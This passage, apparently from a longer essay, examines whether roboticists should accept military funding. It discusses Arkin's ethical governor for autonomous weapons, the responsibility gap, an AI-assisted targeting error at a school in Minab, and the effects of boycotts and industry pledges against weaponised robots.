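Kuipers's story of successive renewals can be turned into an argument against taking even the first grant:

1. A laboratory that takes military money comes to depend on it to support students.
2. At each renewal, the sponsor can ask for a little more military relevance, and each request is small enough to accept.
3. After a decade or two, the researcher is doing work that he would have refused at the start.
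4. Someone who wants to avoid that work should not take the first grant.

However, accepting one renewal doesn't force a researcher to accept the next. A careful person could set a limit in advance, keep a civilian grant alongside the military one, and stop on reaching the limit. Kuipers anticipates this objection when he says that by the end "you have become a different person", since the researcher will have changed somewhat between setting the limit and having to enforce it.

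That is a serious worry, but it does not show that the person's later view is mistaken. Someone who has spent years talking to soldiers may have learned something about why they want the machine. The danger also varies, because a professor with a permanent post and several civilian grants can give up military money more easily than one whose students all depend on Navy funding.

Whole universities can become dependent too. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that Carnegie Mellon gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Defense Department. Quantum Scientists for Disarmament argue that such a university could withdraw only by radically restructuring its finances. In *University robotics*, an opinion article in a student newspaper, Schloerb (1982) feared that a similar dependence was beginning at the University of Michigan, though this was a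 prediction and not a documented change. A former Pentagon research director had arrived and was trying to direct more of the university's work, including that of its robotics centre, towards military needs.

### What the Pentagon asked for between 2007 and 2023

Widder and colleagues studied the Defense Department's calls for proposals. They began with 46,175 calls from the US government's public grants database, of which 9,292 came from the Defense Department. They kept only PDF files, which left 7,187 documents issued between late 2007 and late 2023.

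The researchers used three computer tools to explore the documents. A searchable database let them look for keywords, dates and agencies. A clustering program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, which identified programmes that the department reissues regularly. A topic model, which detects words that tend to occur together, sorted passages into 40 themes. The researchers then read selected documents closely, including three long-running programmes of basic research and a set of DARPA calls that mentioned AI.

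Calls for basic research often referred to war. In 2024, the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "blue sky" research but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. The programme also aimed to train students for the defence workforce. The Army Research Office asked for research on lidar, a laser sensor that many robots use to measure distance, and suggested that it could help target field artillery. Another call, for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", offered to pay for the core work as basic research and described how researchers could get further money for applied research. This resembles the later renewals in Kuipers's story, except that the sponsor announced the possibility of applied funding at the outset.

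Widder and colleagues also describe a habit they call "one small problem". Officials praise a technique, point out that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and ask for research to fix this. They thus use both the technique's past success and its remaining failures as reasons for more funding. For example, a 2021 call praised reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on practical problems.

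The purpose of a research topic could change while someone was working on it. In 2016, the fellowship's neuroscience section presented brain-computer interfaces as an aid to recovery from traumatic brain injury. In later years, officials wanted interfaces that would integrate soldiers with AI systems. Someone who had joined the programme to help injured people could have encountered this new purpose without leaving neuroscience.

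But academics also influenced the military. Funding calls tended to mention fashionable techniques shortly after academics had taken them up. In 2017 and 2018, officials were still complaining of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and several calls forbade applicants to use it. A few years later, officials wrote as if its military use were inevitable. Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment", which fits their evidence better than the idea that the military dictated what academics studied.

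The study supports Kuipers's claim that sponsors ask for military relevance, even in research they call basic. It cannot show that researchers drift, because Widder and colleagues did not examine the contracts the department awarded or follow anyone from one renewal to the next. A roboticist may add a paragraph about battlefields to please the reviewers and then do the work she had planned, or she may read the call and decide not to apply.

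The study also cannot establish how common such language is. Widder and colleagues call their analysis indicative rather than comprehensive, and because they openly criticise military funding, they may have been drawn to the most striking passages. Gururaja acknowledges that military money partly supports his own work, though not this project, so it is possible to take the money and still criticise it.

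On this evidence, the drift argument is a matter of prudence. It gives pacifists a reasonable ground for refusing all military funding, because they could not accept where the drift might lead. Other roboticists could guard against drift by keeping a second sponsor and judging every renewal as if it were a new grant.

### Five reasons from a robotics magazine

Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan (2019) compare two controversies in *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think*, a column in *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*. One was over donations to MIT's Media Lab from Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender. The other was over Google's work for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used computer vision to analyse drone video. They give five reasons to think carefully about a source of money, but do not tell roboticists to refuse all military funding.

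Its first reason is that taking money from someone society condemns can cause a scandal that damages a laboratory, even if the research is innocent. But scandal depends on public opinion, and most universities are happy to announce a defence contract. Bretl and colleagues themselves call guilt by association a flawed process, though a real one. The risk of scandal is at most a reason to avoid a programme while it is notorious.

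Bretl and colleagues also warn that bad money can lead people to do bad things. In both controversies, leaders concealed the source of the funds from the public and their own staff. Disclosure would solve that problem, but it would not prevent the other wrong that Bretl and colleagues have in mind, which is contributing to unlawful killing by drones. That wrong is a reason to refuse particular projects.

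Their point about reputation applies to some researchers more than others. Two people who resigned from the Media Lab were working on social justice and thought they would lose their credibility because of Epstein's money. A roboticist who advises a disarmament campaign might lose credibility by taking money from an arms company, but one who designs warehouse grippers probably would not.

The argument from influence applies more widely. Funders give grants partly to change what researchers study, and armed forces want research that serves military ends. Someone who takes their money therefore helps them steer robotics towards those ends. Bretl and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that civilian funders also steer research. The US National Science Foundation's National Robotics Initiative aimed to change how roboticists work, and 22 per cent of the pairs of coauthors it funded were new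 collaborations. Bretl and colleagues approve of that programme's influence, so their objection must be to the direction in which the military steers research. Someone who approves of a particular military project has no reason to object to being steered towards it.

The argument is stronger when applied to the whole of robotics. Even if every military grant paid for something harmless, a field that relied on those grants might neglect problems that soldiers do not have, such as lifting a frail person out of bed. Bryson, who defends taking the money, concedes that it may distort the range of basic research. But one professor's refusal barely changes the balance, while a larger civilian budget would change it directly. The argument therefore supports reforming research funding much more than it supports any kind of individual refusal.

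The fifth reason, legitimation, goes as follows:

1. The public respects scientists as independent experts.
2. A funder can advertise the admirable projects that it pays for.
3. The advertising makes its other activities more acceptable, including those that the scientists oppose.
4. Scientists who oppose those activities should not lend the funder their names.

This argument applies to harmless projects at least as much as to weapons, since a rescue robot makes better publicity than a missile. Examples of such publicity are easy to find. According to The Village Voice, DARPA was boasting of its part in the Internet and GPS in 2003, while it faced harsh criticism for schemes such as the surveillance programme Total Information Awareness.

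But unlike Epstein, the army of a democracy already gets respectability from elected governments and the law, so one robotics grant can add very little. Refusers may reply that many small endorsements add up, but Bretl and colleagues offer no evidence of how much. If the effect is real, it supports blanket refusal by people who reject what armed forces do in general. But someone who objects only to drone strikes could take money for a rescue robot and criticise the strikes in public, which would make the grant much less useful as an endorsement.

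### Refusal as a message

Kuipers also defended his refusal as a testimony. Accepting seemingly benign funding, he told Trinity News, "doesn't send a clear message to others". His refusal is meant to tell people that he objects to war, and they would be less likely to understand that if he took the Navy's money for some of his robots. By this reasoning, he must refuse all military funding.

A selective refuser's rule, "I don't build weapons," may be less clear in practice than refusing all military money. Widder and colleagues describe a debate at Carnegie Mellon in which the category of non-weapons research included Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, because the university itself had not built any weapons onto it. Outsiders can easily check whether a laboratory takes military money, but they would find it much harder to check whether its projects count as weapons.

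Testimony needs an audience, so a person who quietly ignores DARPA's calls for proposals is not testifying. Kuipers reached an audience by lecturing on why he does not take military funding.

This argument supports blanket refusal more directly than the others do, because accepting even a harmless grant would blur the message. But it works only for someone who holds the view that blanket refusal expresses. If a roboticist who supports her country's right to defend itself declined every military grant, people would reasonably but wrongly conclude that she was a pacifist.

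### The Internet, GPS and a grant for non-violence

Defenders of military funding often mention the Internet and GPS. Bryson writes that anyone who rejects research because the military paid for it should not use the Internet. Someone who had declined to sign an open letter against autonomous weapons made a related argument in The Conversation. If military applications tarnish a field, they wrote, then AI was "born tarnished", because Alan Turing built his machine at Bletchley Park for signals intelligence.

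These examples prove that military money can produce great civilian benefits, but not that the benefits had to come from a military budget or that the next grant will produce similar ones. The military connection also had drawbacks, since computer science departments without a Defense Department contract could not connect to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. Roboticists can consistently use the Internet while refusing DARPA's money. Using an existing network does not help anyone develop a weapon, and it no more signals approval of how the network was funded than driving on a road signals approval of how the government paid for it.

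Horgan gives a better example, DARPA's 1968 grant to Gene Sharp, a political scientist who studied non-violent resistance. The grant helped Sharp begin a series of books that reportedly inspired opposition movements in Serbia, Ukraine, Georgia, Tunisia and Egypt. He defended it by arguing that defence departments ought to fund research into alternatives to violence. A pacifist who considered only the consequences would have had good reason to accept the money.

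Sharp's grant may have been unusual. In 2005 Horgan took money to send a defence contractor ideas on fighting terrorism, and the contractor rejected his suggestion to distribute Sharp's writings as "too political". Still, one good grant refutes the claim that military money always serves violence. It doesn't affect the argument from testimony, because that argument doesn't depend on what the money pays for.

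The article in The Conversation also argues that AI researchers should engage with autonomous weapons because they have the expertise to study the risks and find out which of a soldier's tasks machines can safely do. That may be a good reason to study the weapons, but researchers could do much of that work with civilian money.

### Taking the money away from weapons

The physicist Peter Zimmerman opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield known as Star Wars. Yet he told The Village Voice that he had always advised friends to take its money and "do some useful physics with it instead of seeing it wasted". He seems to reason that the government will spend the money anyway, so scientists should accept it and use it for good research rather than let it go to a bad weapon.

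Three scientists answered this kind of argument in 2025, after being invited to a quantum physics conference that two US military institutions were helping to fund. They sent the other speakers an open letter and later reported on the replies for the International Union of Scientists. IMI's *Wissenschaft* (2025), a notice from a German group that monitors militarisation, quotes their report. They found that some physicists suffered from a "Robin Hood syndrome", believing that they were diverting funds from weapons to peaceful purposes. The three replied that accepting the money makes close ties with the military feel routine and huge military budgets seem inevitable, when scientists should be campaigning to move those funds to education and other civil services.

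One laboratory's refusal of military funding does not move any money to schools, because the agency can fund another applicant, whose work may be better or worse. Campaigning against military spending is more direct, and a scientist can do it with or without a grant. *Scientists against rearmament* (Rovelli, Del Santo and Vidotto, 2025), for example, asks scientists to oppose the European Union's plan to rearm.

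Passmore's dilemma is a greater problem for Zimmerman's advice. If the research is useless to the military, the scientist has probably misled the sponsor about its value, and if it is useful, the scientist has not diverted anything. Douglas Osheroff, a Nobel laureate in physics, gave The Village Voice an example of the second case. As a student, he helped observe the centre of the Milky Way in infrared light with money from the Air Force. The observations also gave the Air Force a map of the bright background against which it would have to pick out incoming missiles. Osheroff saw nothing wrong with this, but he did not think he was taking anything away from defence.

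Sponsors also try to prevent diversion. Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, argued that the department designed its research programmes intelligently to meet projected military needs, and the calls that Widder and colleagues read support this view. Zimmerman's advice makes most sense for a badly run programme whose officials know what they are buying and do not much mind. In that case, a selective refuser has a good reason to accept, but a pacifist who refuses in order to send a message does not, because observers could not tell a clever diversion from ordinary collaboration.

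### Who pays for a refusal

Declining a grant may do a professor little harm, but it is most likely to hurt the student whose stipend the grant would have covered and the junior researcher whose contract is ending. Steven Aftergood told The Village Voice that most people cannot afford to exclude an entire funding agency when money is tight. On this view, it is unfair for professors to follow their consciences when their students bear the loss.

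But a professor who accepts the grant also makes a choice for the students, who must then work on a military project or find another laboratory. A professor can avoid much of the unfairness by announcing the rule before students join and securing civilian money first. Avoiding it is harder in the middle of a project, when refusing a renewal could leave someone without an income. The fairest time to refuse is therefore before the first grant, and the drift argument also supports refusing then.

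How much scientists stand to lose also affects who ought to refuse. Bretl and colleagues think that established scientists have a particular responsibility to show junior colleagues that they can work in line with their principles. A doctoral student on a temporary contract may not be able to take the risk that a tenured professor can. Quantum Scientists for Disarmament acknowledge that many researchers have very few sources of money, and that institutions in poorer countries can find it almost impossible to turn down offers from powerful countries' defence departments. The group opposes all military funding of research, but says it aims to change the system rather than target individuals, and it welcomes scientists with military grants to the debate.

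More than 250 quantum scientists had signed the group's manifesto when Physics World published *Quantum scientists release ‘manifesto’ opposing the militarization of quantum research*. Marco Cattaneo, who helped write it, told the magazine that scientists could not stop all military uses of the technology but could still press public universities to exclude such uses. A university-wide rule would spread the burden of refusing more evenly than a single professor's decision. It would also bind colleagues who believe they have a duty to help defend their country.

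## Would military robots fight more lawfully than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist whose laboratory ran the 2007 survey on lethal robots, took military money for a kind of project that many selective refusers would avoid. He proposed it to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received three years of funding, according to Communications of the ACM. He wanted to know whether robots that decide for themselves when to use lethal force could obey the laws of war better than soldiers. If they could, the research might save civilians, and a roboticist who turned down such a grant would give up a chance to help.

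Arkin assumed that wars would continue and expected armies to send autonomous robots to fight in them. In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, Arkin and Moshkina cite the scandals at Abu Ghraib and Haditha in Iraq as examples of soldiers breaking the rules, and suggest that robots might eventually be "more humane than human beings" in war. At that stage they declined to say whether armies should use such machines.

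This is probably the best case for taking the money, because it defends weapons research and not just harmless projects with a military sponsor. On Arkin's reasoning, a machine's danger makes it more important that somebody conscientious works on its restraints, whereas a selective refuser avoids the project because of that danger.

### Why a robot might behave better

In a 2017 chapter for the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), Arkin gave six reasons why robots might one day outperform soldiers. The most persuasive is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a driver reach under the seat may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. A robot could wait, and the worst result would be a wrecked machine. It would also feel no fear or anger, so it would not take revenge for a dead comrade.

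Arkin also mentions the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks part of the cause may have been "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress ignore or distort information that contradicts what they expect. He believes designers could build robots without this weakness, and he expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources before firing. He adds that a robot serving alongside soldiers could report their violations, and that its presence might discourage them.

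Robots could have these advantages, but an army might not want all of them. Arkin and Moshkina's own definition of an autonomous robot allows for one that kills to preserve itself, and a general who has paid a great deal for a machine may prefer that kind. A robot with a camera could report soldiers' crimes without being armed.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin and his students wrote software to hold an armed robot to the laws of war. They called it an *ethical governor*, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the machinery that carries them out.

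Before a mission, people give the governor two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may fire. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for that mission and specify what the robot must attack. When the robot finds a possible target, the process runs as follows:

1. The robot's control software proposes an action, such as dropping a bomb.
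2. The governor turns information from sensors, maps and orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area". It also needs a measure of how certain the robot is that it has identified the target correctly. If this falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better view.
3. The governor checks the prohibitions. If even one applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
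4. It checks the obligations. If none of them requires force, it blocks the attack.
5. If force is required, it compares weapons and release positions, looking for the one that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings.
6. It weighs the remaining harm against the military necessity of the attack. If the harm is too great, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

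In logical notation, the robot may fire only if

T ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

where T means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is an obligation that applies, and P means that the expected harm is proportionate. One true F is enough to prevent an attack. The absence of any F is not enough to allow one, because at least one O must also be true. The robot therefore holds its fire unless it has a positive reason to attack.

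### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain.

In one scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy inside a permitted "kill zone". There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The control software proposes an attack. The governor confirms that the aircraft has identified the convoy and that the convoy is inside the zone. No prohibition forbids attacking the convoy itself, and one obligation is to engage enemy convoys, so the governor goes on to choose a weapon.

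The governor evaluates the bomb, which the team rated as 90 per cent effective against a small convoy, compared with 20 per cent for a Hellfire. It rejects one release position because the blast would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. It also rejects any position that would damage the apartment building, because the team had rated the military necessity of targets like the convoy at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their table permits only low collateral damage at that level. It selects a position that spares both buildings, although the people in the taxi may die.

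In a simpler scenario, enemy soldiers attend a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack at the third step because it treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark.

The demonstrations show that software can apply such rules when it has a correct description of the scene. They don't compare the robot with soldiers, and the figures for the weapons were hypothetical. The harder questions are where the description comes from and who sets the figures.

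### Telling a fighter from a civilian

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, argued that robots could not reliably distinguish fighters from civilians. A tank is fairly easy to recognise, but many fighters wear ordinary clothes. Programmers also get little help from the law, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant.

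Recognising surrender is at least as difficult. Under the governor's instructions, the robot should hold its fire if a target has surrendered or is wounded, and tell friendly troops to take a prisoner. But it may not be able to tell whether a man lying still beside a rifle is wounded or taking aim.

Arkin acknowledged that his research relied heavily on the assumption that robots could identify targets accurately, though he believed this would eventually be possible. Until then, his safeguard is the certainty threshold, since a robot can wait when its confidence in an identification is too low. This works well if the robot's confidence is low whenever it is likely to be wrong. It fails if the robot assigns high confidence to a mistaken identification, for instance because the enemy has started using a kind of vehicle that the designers had only seen civilians drive. Raising the threshold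 would prevent some errors, but an army might then find that the robot hardly ever fires, and lower it again.

### How much harm is a convoy worth?

The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Sharkey distinguished the easy problem of proportionality, choosing the weapon and aim that will do the least harm, from the hard problem of deciding whether the target is worth that harm.

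Arkin's governor solves the easy problem, because people had already solved the hard one when they rated the convoy's importance at 2 and decided how much collateral damage the table would allow at each level. The same table permits even high collateral damage at level 5. The residents of the apartment building were therefore safe partly because someone thought small convoys were not very important, whereas an outright prohibition protected the hospital.

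Arkin acknowledges this kind of difficulty in his UNODA chapter, where he writes that ethical rules are usually abstract and imprecise, that they can conflict, and that it may be unclear how to carry them out even when they plainly apply. A governor works best with rules that a designer can draw on a map. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, for example, used similar constraints to keep unmanned undersea vehicles out of forbidden areas during a search.

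A defender of the table could fairly reply that officers also judge proportionality badly, often in a hurry, and that lawyers can inspect a table before anyone is in danger. But a convoy's importance can change within minutes. A 2 is too low if the convoy is about to shell a town, and may be too high if its crews are trying to desert. A robot with a fixed table would miss the change unless someone updated the number, and that person would be making the judgement the robot was supposed to make.

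### Who answers for the machine's mistakes?

In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed when a truly autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could choose the wrong target, and they cannot foresee everything it will do. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. This lack of anyone to hold responsible is known as the *responsibility gap*. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Sharkey also worried that, in practice, the many people who help make and deploy a robot could each blame another.

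Arkin replies that Sparrow's argument depends on a stronger kind of autonomy than his robots have. He writes that roboticists use "autonomy" to mean only the delegation of decisions to a machine that a human has programmed, and that commanders still define the mission. His design also includes a "responsibility advisor" that explains to operators what they are responsible for, and the robot may use lethal force only after someone has accepted that responsibility. Designers might also be blamed, since most of the roboticists in Arkin's survey said they would hold them significantly responsible for an autonomous robot's lethal error.

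This works well for foreseeable faults. If testers find that a robot confuses ambulances with troop carriers and an officer deploys it anyway, the officer is to blame. But if the robot fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, a court could still hold the officer responsible because he signed for it. He would then be answering for something he could not have predicted, which is the unfairness that concerned Sparrow.

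An army could decide that whoever deploys such a machine is liable for any harm it does, much as the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for an attack that nobody expected. Victims' families would then know who was liable, and commanders would have a reason to be careful. This might not satisfy someone who wants the guilty punished, because there might be no guilty person. The responsibility gap is therefore a strong reason to settle liability before deploying a robot, but a weaker reason for a permanent ban, particularly if the robot would kill far fewer civilians than soldiers would.

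### If the machine made fewer mistakes

Some critics would oppose autonomous weapons even if they fought more lawfully than soldiers. They think the decision to kill a person should be made only by someone who understands what a life is worth and is capable of mercy. In their view, a machine that matches people to a target description treats them as objects, which violates their dignity even when the description is correct.

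Arkin is concerned about the civilians who would otherwise die. If soldiers capturing a town would unlawfully kill 20 civilians and robots would kill five, someone who insists on sending the soldiers has to justify the additional 15 deaths. The victims would probably take no comfort in knowing that a human had pulled the trigger. Existing ways of fighting are often impersonal too, since an artillery crew, for example, may never see the people its shells kill.

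But the artillery crew, or the officer directing it, did decide to fire at that place at that time. Critics can also say that societies refuse to give up certain rights even to save lives, and that a right not to have a machine decide one's death might be among them. The disagreement is about whether such a right exists and how many lives it outweighs, and improving the robots would not resolve it. This question matters only if robots would make fewer mistakes than soldiers, which is still a prediction.

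Arkin has not asked armies to rely on this prediction. In 2013, when the UN expert Christof Heyns called on countries to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots, Arkin supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology could comply with international law. He opposed an outright ban as premature because it would end research that might show whether robots could protect civilians. In the 2017 chapter, he wrote that ethical autonomy was in the very early stages of basic research and probably "a decade or two away" from use in battle.

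Arkin's position is consistent, but it leaves the Army free to use the work on autonomy without the ethical controls. Communications of the ACM noted that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use his system. The research has at least one civilian use. Arkin's chapter describes a governor, based on occupational therapy manuals, that helps a small robot intervene when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver begin to break down.

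### Targeting software and the school in Minab

Armed forces have adopted AI that helps people choose targets. The United States used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, in its 2026 war against Iran. Senior officials said that it identified priority targets and helped select weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, less than two weeks into the war, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

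On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has investigated but has not published its report, and officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The best account of its findings comes from current and former officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, as summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

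The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017 and that it had a football pitch by 2018. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The old label then went into Maven, and the school was recommended as a target for the first day.

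Several people could have caught the error. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that, with Maven's help, part of the targeting work took minutes instead of hours. Central Command had also cut its civilian harm prevention team from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site.

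Other reports point to causes besides too much trust in the software. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-check old intelligence and that officials ignored them to save time, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Gizmodo recounted that early in the inquiry, officials had called AI an "unlikely" cause and suggested human error. An analysis in Lawfare blames the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, not the use of AI in it. These explanations are compatible, because slow human checks might have caught the bad label and the software made it easier to skip them.

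A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the failure to verify that the school was a military target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

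The Minab strike did not test Arkin's design. Maven assisted a human targeting process, and the head of Central Command said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. These accounts also do not describe anything like a governor that could have blocked the missiles.

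A governor with a rule against attacking schools would still have permitted the strike if its only information was the database entry, which listed the site as a Guard facility. Arkin could answer that his robot would also have cameras, which might have picked out the football pitch. But the robot would then have to give the camera images more weight than an official military record, and an army might be reluctant to allow that.

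The available figures on machine vision are discouraging. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Times. The software may have improved since. Identifying objects is only part of deciding whether an attack is lawful, but Arkin expected machines to do that part better than people.

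Weapons used in Ukraine come closer to the kind of machine Arkin had in mind. Russia has been using drones that can identify and strike a target without an operator making the final decision, and in July 2026 one of them hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, Common Dreams reported. One strike cannot show how often such drones make mistakes, or whether a human pilot would have spared the petrol station. Testing Arkin's claim that robots could do better than soldiers would require comparing the error rates of both in similar conditions, using drones whose designers had at least tried to make them obey the law.

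## Has refusal changed what gets built?

When a roboticist turns down a military project, somebody else may build the same machine. The effect of a refusal therefore depends largely on *replaceability*, the extent to which others do the work the refuser declines. Wiener and Potter both accepted that refusing would not keep their work out of weapons.

### A student and a specialist

In the simplest model, the effect of refusing is the refuser's contribution multiplied by the share of it that nobody replaces:

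effect = C × (1 − r)

C is the work the refuser would have done, and r is how replaceable the refuser is, from 0 if nobody takes over the work to 1 if a substitute does all of it just as well.

Suppose a graduate student would have done 12 months of useful work on the navigation software of an armed robot, but refuses. The laboratory has plenty of applicants, and the next one would achieve 95 per cent as much, so the project loses 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 months of work, or about 18 days. If the person refusing were instead one of the few in the world who understand a certain kind of sensor, the best available substitute might achieve only 40 per cent as much. The project would then lose 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 months of work, 12 times as much.

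These figures are invented, but they show that the effect of a refusal can be out of proportion to the sacrifice. The student might give up a career to delay the project by 18 days, while the specialist, who has other sponsors waiting, gives up very little. Most grant refusals probably have an effect closer to the student's, because an agency that issues a public call usually has other proposals to choose from. Armed forces acquired accurate cruise missiles without Kuipers's robot maps.

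The model leaves out delay. If the laboratory needs four months to find and train another student, the robot may be four months late, which is much worse for the project than losing 18 days of work. A delay matters most when a war might end or a treaty might take effect in the meantime.

The substitute also has to leave other work. Part of the loss falls on hospitals if she was working on hospital robots. If she was designing a different weapon, work on that weapon slows, and the refusal has held back weapons in general more than the formula suggests.

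Specialists also become harder to replace as more of them refuse. Suppose five specialists could each do a job that needs only one of them. The first four refusals have no effect, because somebody is still available, and the fifth stops the project. Under the formula, the fifth person gets all the credit, despite needing the other four to refuse as well. Because the refusals only work together, objectors have a good reason to organise. A public refusal may also persuade people who had not been asked to do the work. Wiener's letter probably had no effect on the missile, but it reached the readers of a national magazine.

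Leaving a project can also make the result worse, a possibility the formula leaves out. If a conscientious engineer would have insisted on a way to abort an attack and her replacement does not, her refusal has made the weapon more dangerous. The officer who invited Borenstein to come and explain the dangers of his ideas was appealing to this kind of influence. But a junior engineer may have little influence to lose, and sponsors also influence researchers, as Kuipers's story of successive renewals illustrates.

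### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018, KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems to apply artificial intelligence to defence. The centre's planned research included navigation for unmanned undersea vehicles and software for recognising and tracking objects. In April, more than 50 researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or collaborate with them until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

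KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, quickly replied that the university had no intention of developing such weapons. Toby Walsh, the Australian AI researcher who had organised the boycott, called it off within days.

KAIST had not been relying on the boycotters to build anything, so it hardly mattered that the university could hire other engineers. The boycotters were refusing to collaborate with KAIST, which could not easily find another international research community to work with. This gave them more leverage than somebody who turns down a grant, although only over an institution that cares what foreign academics think of it.

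The boycotters got the promise they had asked for, but it is much less clear that they changed any machine. The centre stayed open with the same partner, and software that tracks objects could end up in a weapon that another organisation assembles. If KAIST had never planned to build autonomous weapons, as Shin maintained, the promise did not require it to change its plans. The promise may have discouraged staff from proposing such a weapon later, but the boycott did not lead to any publicly known cancellation.

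### Google leaves Project Maven, and Maven continues

Google's employees had a different kind of leverage in 2018, since the company needed them to do the work. When they learned that Google was secretly helping the Pentagon analyse drone video for Project Maven, several thousand of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project immediately. Google said the technology was for "nonoffensive uses only" because it flagged images for people to review. Bretl and colleagues call that claim absurd, since analysing drone video is a key step in choosing whom to kill.

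Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract, though leaked emails showed that this small initial contract was meant to lead to a deal worth up to $250 million a year. In June 2018 it also published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons, but it would not rule out contracts similar to Maven in future. Bretl and colleagues note reports by late 2019 that Google had gone back even on its commitment to leave Maven.

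Google dropped the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two senior executives explained the change by saying that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. A year later, the Pentagon was close to a new deal with Google, according to a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams.

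The protest against Maven changed what Google promised and, for a time, what some of its engineers worked on, but it did not stop the Pentagon from getting the software. Microsoft and Amazon were already competing for related contracts in 2019, and US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to choose targets in Iran in 2026.

Google's refusal may have caused a delay or left the Pentagon with a worse product than Google would have made, but this is hard to check from outside the programme. If Google had stayed, its engineers might have built better safeguards into the system that recommended the school in Minab as a target. However, the secrecy of the original contract already made it harder to influence the project from within.

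### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Unitree and Open Robotics signed an open letter against putting weapons on general-purpose robots. They promised not to do it themselves and asked the rest of the industry to make the same promise.

Open Robotics maintains ROS, a free set of software tools that robot builders use around the world. Its *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) says that the letter put into writing policies the organisation had followed since its foundation. Signing therefore did not require Open Robotics to change its behaviour. The organisation also acknowledged that its permissive software licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep the software out of weapons. It refuses to give weapon makers its expertise or labour, but they can download its code like anyone else.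 In the model's terms, Open Robotics never withdraws its software, which is probably its largest contribution.

Companies that sell robots have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a customer can bolt a gun onto a robot sold unarmed. Footage from a Chinese military exercise with Cambodia in 2024 showed rifle-carrying robot dogs that looked very much like Unitree's. An army can buy a commercial robot through a dealer and modify it, so the resemblance does not prove that Unitree broke its promise.

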